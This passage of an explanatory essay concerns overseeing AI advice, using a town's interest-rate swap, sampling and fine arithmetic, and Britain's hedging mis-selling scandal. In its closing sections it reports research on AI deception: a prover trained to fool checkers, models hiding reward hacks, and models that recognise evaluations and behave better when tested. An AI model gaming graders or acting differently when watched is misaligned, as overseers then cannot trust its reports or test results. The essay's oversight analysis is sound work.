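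People with little time to check also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that model's, and people got worse at catching the sneaky prover's mistakes. The same training could therefore produce a very good deceiver if its reward favored the wrong solutions, and an overseer has to trust the developer about which model it received.

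Dividing the work between two models might avoid some of the loss in accuracy. One model would find the answer by any method, and another would rewrite the solution for the checker. Mathematicians already work this way when they translate a finished result into a proof language, as Ramos and colleagues did with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The rewritten solution wouldn't show how the first model found the answer. This matters only if the checker is fallible, because the second model might then learn to make a wrong answer look right.

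### Sorting advice

An overseer should break advice into separate claims and proposed actions before deciding how to handle it, since a single recommendation often contains several kinds. For each one, the overseer can ask whether a procedure they trust would give a definite yes or no, and whether a yes would settle the matter. If so, they should run the check and ignore how persuasive the adviser is. If no such procedure exists, they should assume the advice is as bad as it could be. Advice is boundable if someone other than the adviser can work out the most harm it could do, including through repeated mistakes, and the overseer could tolerate that harm.

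| Advice to the town | Group | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "The swap costs $2.3 million in a year if rates rise by three points" | Checkable | Put the numbers into the formula |
| "This contract is the bank's standard form" | Checkable | Compare the two texts by computer |
| "The swap will probably save money over ten years" | Boundable | Cap the rate, or sign for a smaller amount |
| "Let the agent tidy up the town's files" | Boundable | Keep a copy somewhere the agent can't reach |
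| "Merge the fire service with the next town's" | Neither | Get independent reviews, and look for a smaller first step |

Overseers will be tempted to move advice into the wrong row. A 40-page merger plan may contain a hundred figures that the treasurer can confirm, but the plan can be a mistake even if every figure is right. A cap that covers only money can mislead in a similar way. The town could limit spending on the merger to $50,000 and still lose its experienced firefighters, who might not come back. Sharing one fire station for a year would be a better first step, provided the town keeps its own crews and equipment so that it can undo the change.

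## Sampling, records and compensation after the fact

If the town shares one fire station for a year before deciding on a merger, it can judge the merger plan partly by how that year went. Overseers can likewise check a sample of an adviser's past recommendations, penalize the adviser for bad ones and compensate people who lost money. But someone still has to recognize the bad advice afterward, which is harder when the advice is complex.

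### How many checks it takes

Suppose 1 percent of an AI system's recommendations have a serious flaw. An overseer who picks recommendations at random and recognizes every flaw needs 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. An overseer who recognizes only a fifth of flaws needs about 1,500. The general formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm, is

checks needed = ln(1 − desired chance of finding a flaw) ÷ ln(1 − share flawed × share recognized)

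The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance.

| Share of advice that is flawed | Checker recognizes every flaw | Half of flaws | A fifth | One in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 299 | 1,197 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,497 | 5,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 14,978 | 59,914 |

A clean result therefore means little unless the overseer knows how often the checker recognizes flaws. If 299 checks find no flaws and the checker recognizes every flaw, the overseer can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the advice is flawed. If the checker recognizes only a fifth of flaws, the overseer can only be confident that the figure is below 5 percent. The overseer can estimate the recognition rate before sampling begins by planting known errors, as the town did to test its reviewers.

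Random sampling also works badly when the worst flaws are in a few important cases. Suppose the system gives the town 10,000 recommendations a year, and ten of them concern debts or contracts worth $2 million each. A random sample of 299 will miss all ten about 74 percent of the time. Accountants often deal with this by sampling dollars instead of documents. If the other 9,990 recommendations average $1,000 each, the total is about $30 million. Checking the recommendation containing each 100,000th dollar would cover all ten large ones and about 100 of the rest.

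This method can also miss a swap, because a swap may cost nothing when it is signed. The town should weight each recommendation by the most the town could lose by following it, which is a large amount for the triple-rate swap.

Some flaws, like the swap's, do no visible harm until conditions change. To find them, the checker would have to recalculate the results under bad conditions, such as a year of rising rates.

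### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a penalty deters an offense only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. For advice, the condition is

fine > gain ÷ (share of advice audited × share of flaws recognized)

If a regulator audits 5 percent of sales and its auditors recognize 20 percent of flaws, a dishonest seller faces a 1 percent chance of being caught. To deter the seller, the fine must exceed 100 times the gain. A bank that hides $600,000 in the town's swap would have to face a fine of more than $60 million.

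The regulator chooses how many sales to audit, but the seller can lower the recognition rate by making the product more complicated. If extra conditions in the contract cut it from 20 percent to 5 percent, the necessary fine rises to $240 million. Few courts would impose that for one swap, and a small firm could not pay it. (Shame, lawsuits and lost customers also deter sellers, so the formula overstates the fine needed.)

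Regulators can do much better if one discovery leads them to examine everything the seller sold. Suppose the bank hides $600,000 in each of 100 contracts, and the chance of detection is still 1 percent per contract. Auditors then have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. If they go back through all 100 and find the rest, a total penalty of about $95 million is enough, or 1.6 times what the bank gained. This assumes that investigators can easily recognize a flaw once they know what to look for, which is plausible when a seller has used the same trick repeatedly.

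### Britain's interest rate hedging scandal

Britain carried out a review of this kind. From 2001, and especially between 2005 and 2008, its banks sold thousands of interest rate derivatives to small businesses that had borrowed from them. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated these sales until 2013, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replaced it. The loans themselves were mostly unregulated, which made the problem harder to spot, according to FCA (2021).

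Suppose a hotel with a £1 million variable-rate loan buys a ten-year swap in 2007 that fixes its rate at 5.5 percent. When market rates fall to about 0.5 percent in 2009, the hotel must pay the bank the difference, about £50,000 a year, while competitors without a swap have cheap loans. If traders expect the gap to average three percentage points over the remaining eight years, leaving the contract costs about £240,000. Some products were worse, such as the "structured collar", which could raise the customer's rate when market rates fell.

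The FSA's pilot study, *Interest Rate Hedging Products* (2013), found exit costs above 40 percent of the underlying loan. Many customers had not received enough information to understand how large these costs could be. One contract let the bank leave after five years without charge, and the customer had been misled into believing they could do the same. Banks had also sold hedges that were larger or longer than the loan, and staff bonuses encouraged such sales. Over 90 percent of the 173 sales in the pilot broke at least one rule, although the banks had picked unusually complex cases.

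The FSA heard concerns in 2010 but did little until newspapers and members of Parliament took up the subject in March 2012. That June it made a voluntary agreement with four large banks, and others joined later. The banks agreed to offer compensation automatically for structured collars, review most other products case by case, and ignore the legal time limits on old claims.

The banks and their independent reviewers looked at nearly 31,000 sales. They excluded about 35 percent because the customers counted as "sophisticated". About a tenth of the remaining customers opted out, which left just over 18,000 sales. Around 80 percent of these led to an offer of money, a different hedge or both. By September 2016 customers had accepted about 95 percent of the offers. The accepted offers were worth some £2.2 billion in total, or very roughly £160,000 each.

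Most of these businesses could not have won this money in court, because Britain's conduct rules gave the right to sue to private individuals and most of the customers were companies. The FSA had expected the scheme to take six to twelve months, but most cases were not settled until autumn 2015. Running the scheme cost the banks about £920 million, or 42 pence for every pound of compensation.

### Who counted as sophisticated

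Suitability rules gave all these customers the same legal protection. The FSA first proposed to review sales to all of them, but dropped that plan within about a day after banks objected. The test it adopted excluded customers as sophisticated if they met two of three conditions: turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million or more than 50 employees. Banks could also exclude a smaller customer by showing that the customer had understood the product, but larger customers could not get into the review by showing that they hadn't understood it.

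The pilot showed that a business's size was a poor measure of its understanding. The test could exclude a farm or a bed and breakfast because it owned land and hired seasonal workers. In January 2013 the FSA let such businesses back in if their hedges totaled £10 million or less, but it also excluded many small subsidiaries of large groups.

John Swift, a barrister whom the FCA appointed to review the scheme, reported in December 2021. He accepted that a voluntary agreement was reasonable, because it was faster and more certain than using legal powers. But he called the exclusion a "serious regulatory error", made without adequate justification, consultation or any estimate of whom it would affect. He told the Treasury Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2022) that the FSA had kept no record of why it changed its mind, and that none of the former officials he asked could explain it.

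The Treasury had also pressed the FSA to reduce the cost to the banks, two of which the state partly owned. Swift still concluded that the FSA had made its own decision, and blamed the later concessions mainly on a deadline the FSA had set for itself.

The FCA replied that its predecessor, the FSA, had been right to put the most vulnerable businesses first. It said it had no evidence that the banks would have accepted a scheme that covered everyone. Swift answered that no such evidence could exist, because the FSA had never insisted on one. The FCA admitted poor record-keeping but refused to seek more compensation.

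A group of members of Parliament challenged this refusal in *APPG v FCA* (2025) and lost. The FCA needed only a rational basis for disagreeing with Swift about the exclusion, and the High Court judge found that it had one, without having to decide whether Swift was right. The exclusion stands, although the FCA estimated that banks had mis-sold 11 to 33 percent of the excluded products, with uncompensated losses of £200 million to £3 billion.

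The excluded customers' results suggest that the process mattered a lot. Between 12 and 15 percent of them complained to their bank, and the banks upheld 11 percent of those complaints. These customers may have understood the products better than smaller firms did, but they also had to start the process themselves, without the scheme's independent reviewers or its assumptions in the customer's favor. One such assumption was that a customer would have refused a product with exit costs above 7.5 percent of its notional value. Those who sued did better. Of 193 claims, 63 percent ended in a payment, mostly through settlements, though the banks won 12 of the 14 cases that reached judgment.

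Even inside the scheme, each bank made the first decision about its own sales. The FSA had promised in 2013 that if a bank and its independent reviewer disagreed, the reviewer's view would prevail. Swift found that reviewers could challenge a bank's decision but not override it, and recommended that reviewers make the decisions in future schemes. The FCA rejected the recommendation, mainly because it feared delays.

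### Watching for fast, profitable growth

The FCA's key lesson was to notice when firms are making substantial money from new or rapidly growing products, and to examine those products early. A regulator can do this without valuing any swaps, because it needs only each bank's sales and profits by product. In 2006, it could have used those figures to identify hedges for small businesses as a product to examine, while customers were still satisfied with them.

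Good products also grow quickly and earn money, so a regulator can use growth to decide where to look, but for little else. Someone competent must then examine a few contracts closely. But growth is visible earlier than complaints, which in Britain arrived only after interest rates had collapsed.

The same approach would suit a supplier of AI advice. If its system recommended swaps to three towns last year and to 300 this year, the supplier should have an expert check some of them before interest rates move, and even sooner if most of the new swaps come from one bank.

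### What to record

An organization that relies on AI advice can keep a fuller record than the Bankers Trust tapes at little cost. It should save the exact question, the documents it supplied, the model's version and settings, the answer and any written reasoning the developer provides. It should store all this where the AI system can't change it. Written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer, so the question and documents may be more valuable than the reasoning.

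The organization should also record its own decision and the reasons for it. Swift had more than a million documents from the regulator but still could not find out why the regulator had excluded a third of the sales.

Caputo proposes something similar for US federal agencies. Each would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on every AI system it uses in its decisions, covering the system's purpose, versions, evaluation and monitoring. A large enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies, and would require a new public process. Courts would check whether the agency had audited its system to a set standard, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so oversight should take less work. However, a judge who can't evaluate the model may be unable to evaluate the audit either, and could confirm only that one took place.

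Records must also be kept long enough. British banks had to reconstruct sales from 2001 more than a decade later. If a town signs a ten-year swap on an AI system's advice, it should keep the record of that advice until the ten years are over and it can no longer sue.

### Incident reports and audits under state law

Three American states now require the largest AI developers to report some failures. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table is based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

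| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
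| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these laws would help the treasurer much. In California, a critical safety incident means a death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property through a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. Bad advice about a town's debt doesn't qualify, even if a hundred towns receive it. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so a town couldn't look up whether the model it uses had caused an incident.

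The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. With a 1 percent chance of detection, a penalty of that size would deter only violations worth less than $10,000 to the developer. But the chance of detection depends on which duty is violated. Anyone can see that a developer has failed to publish its safety framework, while only an expert with access to the company could tell that a risk assessment was careless.

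The Illinois audits should improve the odds in the second case. Every large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in the safety of such models and let it see unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. If auditors recognize a fifth of violations, a fine of five times the gain is enough when they examine every large developer, compared with 100 times when they examine one in twenty. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies. The audit also tests compliance with the law, so a developer could pass even if its model gives bad advice.

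California's protection for whistleblowers may matter more than its fines. California bars developers from retaliating against employees who handle safety incidents when they report a serious danger, and these employees can recognize problems that an outside auditor would miss.

### Who pays for bad AI advice

Courts have found it easy to assign responsibility when a company's AI system misstates the company's own rules. An Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travelers after his trip. The policy on the airline's website did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

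Professional firms can also be held responsible for AI-assisted work. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report, after a university researcher found that the report cited work that didn't exist. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report.

In both cases, somebody could look up the right answer. The treasurer would have to prove that the advice was careless when the supplier gave it, and that better advice would have led the town to a different decision. Even if the treasurer proved both, a contract that capped the supplier's liability at its $20,000 fee would cover only about eight days of losses in a year when the swap costs the town an extra $900,000.

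New laws on product liability leave much of this gap open. A European directive that covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. But only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so a town that lost money on a swap could not use it. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective design or missing warnings.

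The British scheme presumed that customers would have refused products with very high exit costs, and the bank had to prove otherwise. A town could make its own claims easier to prove by writing a similar presumption into its contract with an AI supplier. For example, if the supplier couldn't produce a complete log of the advice, the town's account of what the system recommended would stand unless the supplier disproved it.

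### Whether penalties work on an AI system

All these penalties fall on companies and the people who run them. A banker who hears that a colleague has lost a license may immediately behave differently, but fining a developer does not change its model until someone retrains or replaces it.

The arithmetic of deterrence still applies to training, even though training doesn't work through fear. Suppose a shortcut raises a model's score by one point, and the grader catches it one time in a hundred. Training will tend to make the shortcut more common unless the penalty exceeds 100 points. A very large but rare penalty works poorly, because the model may make thousands of attempts without receiving it. A penalty can also train the model to hide the shortcut, as in Google's accident.

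A fine can therefore improve an AI system's advice if it leads the developer to build a better grader. But unlike a dishonest banker, who usually knows what to stop doing, the developer may be unable to find the fault.

But an overseer can run an AI system again. The British reviewers had to judge, years later, what a customer would have done if the bank had explained the exit costs, because nobody could repeat the sales meeting. If the town has kept its records and the supplier has kept the model, an investigator can give the system the same documents and see whether it still recommends the swap. The investigator can then add one sentence about exit costs and see whether the recommendation changes.

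Answers vary between runs, so one repetition isn't enough. If the system recommends a ruinous contract in one run out of ten, 29 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. Rerunning also can't show that a consistent answer is correct. Developers retire old models, so the town should require its supplier to keep the version the town used, or at least to preserve access for investigators.

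Investigators can sometimes look inside the model too. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate. Three found it, using the model's internal workings, its training data and its behavior. The fourth could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer can, and failed. The experiment shows that access helps, but the researchers had planted a single clear objective. A bias that arises by accident may be harder to identify.

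### When a model recognizes the test

Planted cases and reruns are less informative if the model behaves better when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model would have rated the test example as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. The human baseline was 92 percent, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

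Recognizing a test can also change what a model does. OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in one model, o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

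Anthropic tried to remove this effect in its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers located patterns of internal activity associated with recognizing a test and suppressed them while the model worked. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often. This method, which has no equivalent in the inspection of bankers, gives at least a rough idea of how much a good test result depends on the model recognizing the test. But it works only if researchers have found the right patterns. These experiments all used models from 2025, and more capable models are probably better at recognizing tests.

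Software can detect a test and change its behavior without being intelligent. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a program that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

An overseer can similarly compare an AI agent's tests with a random sample of its real work. If the agent takes forbidden shortcuts in 3 of 300 tests but in 15 of 300 real tasks, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The real tasks may have been harder, though, so the overseer should copy them into the test environment and run them again. If the agent takes fewer shortcuts there, it is probably responding to signs that it is being tested, and the overseer should trust its other test results less.
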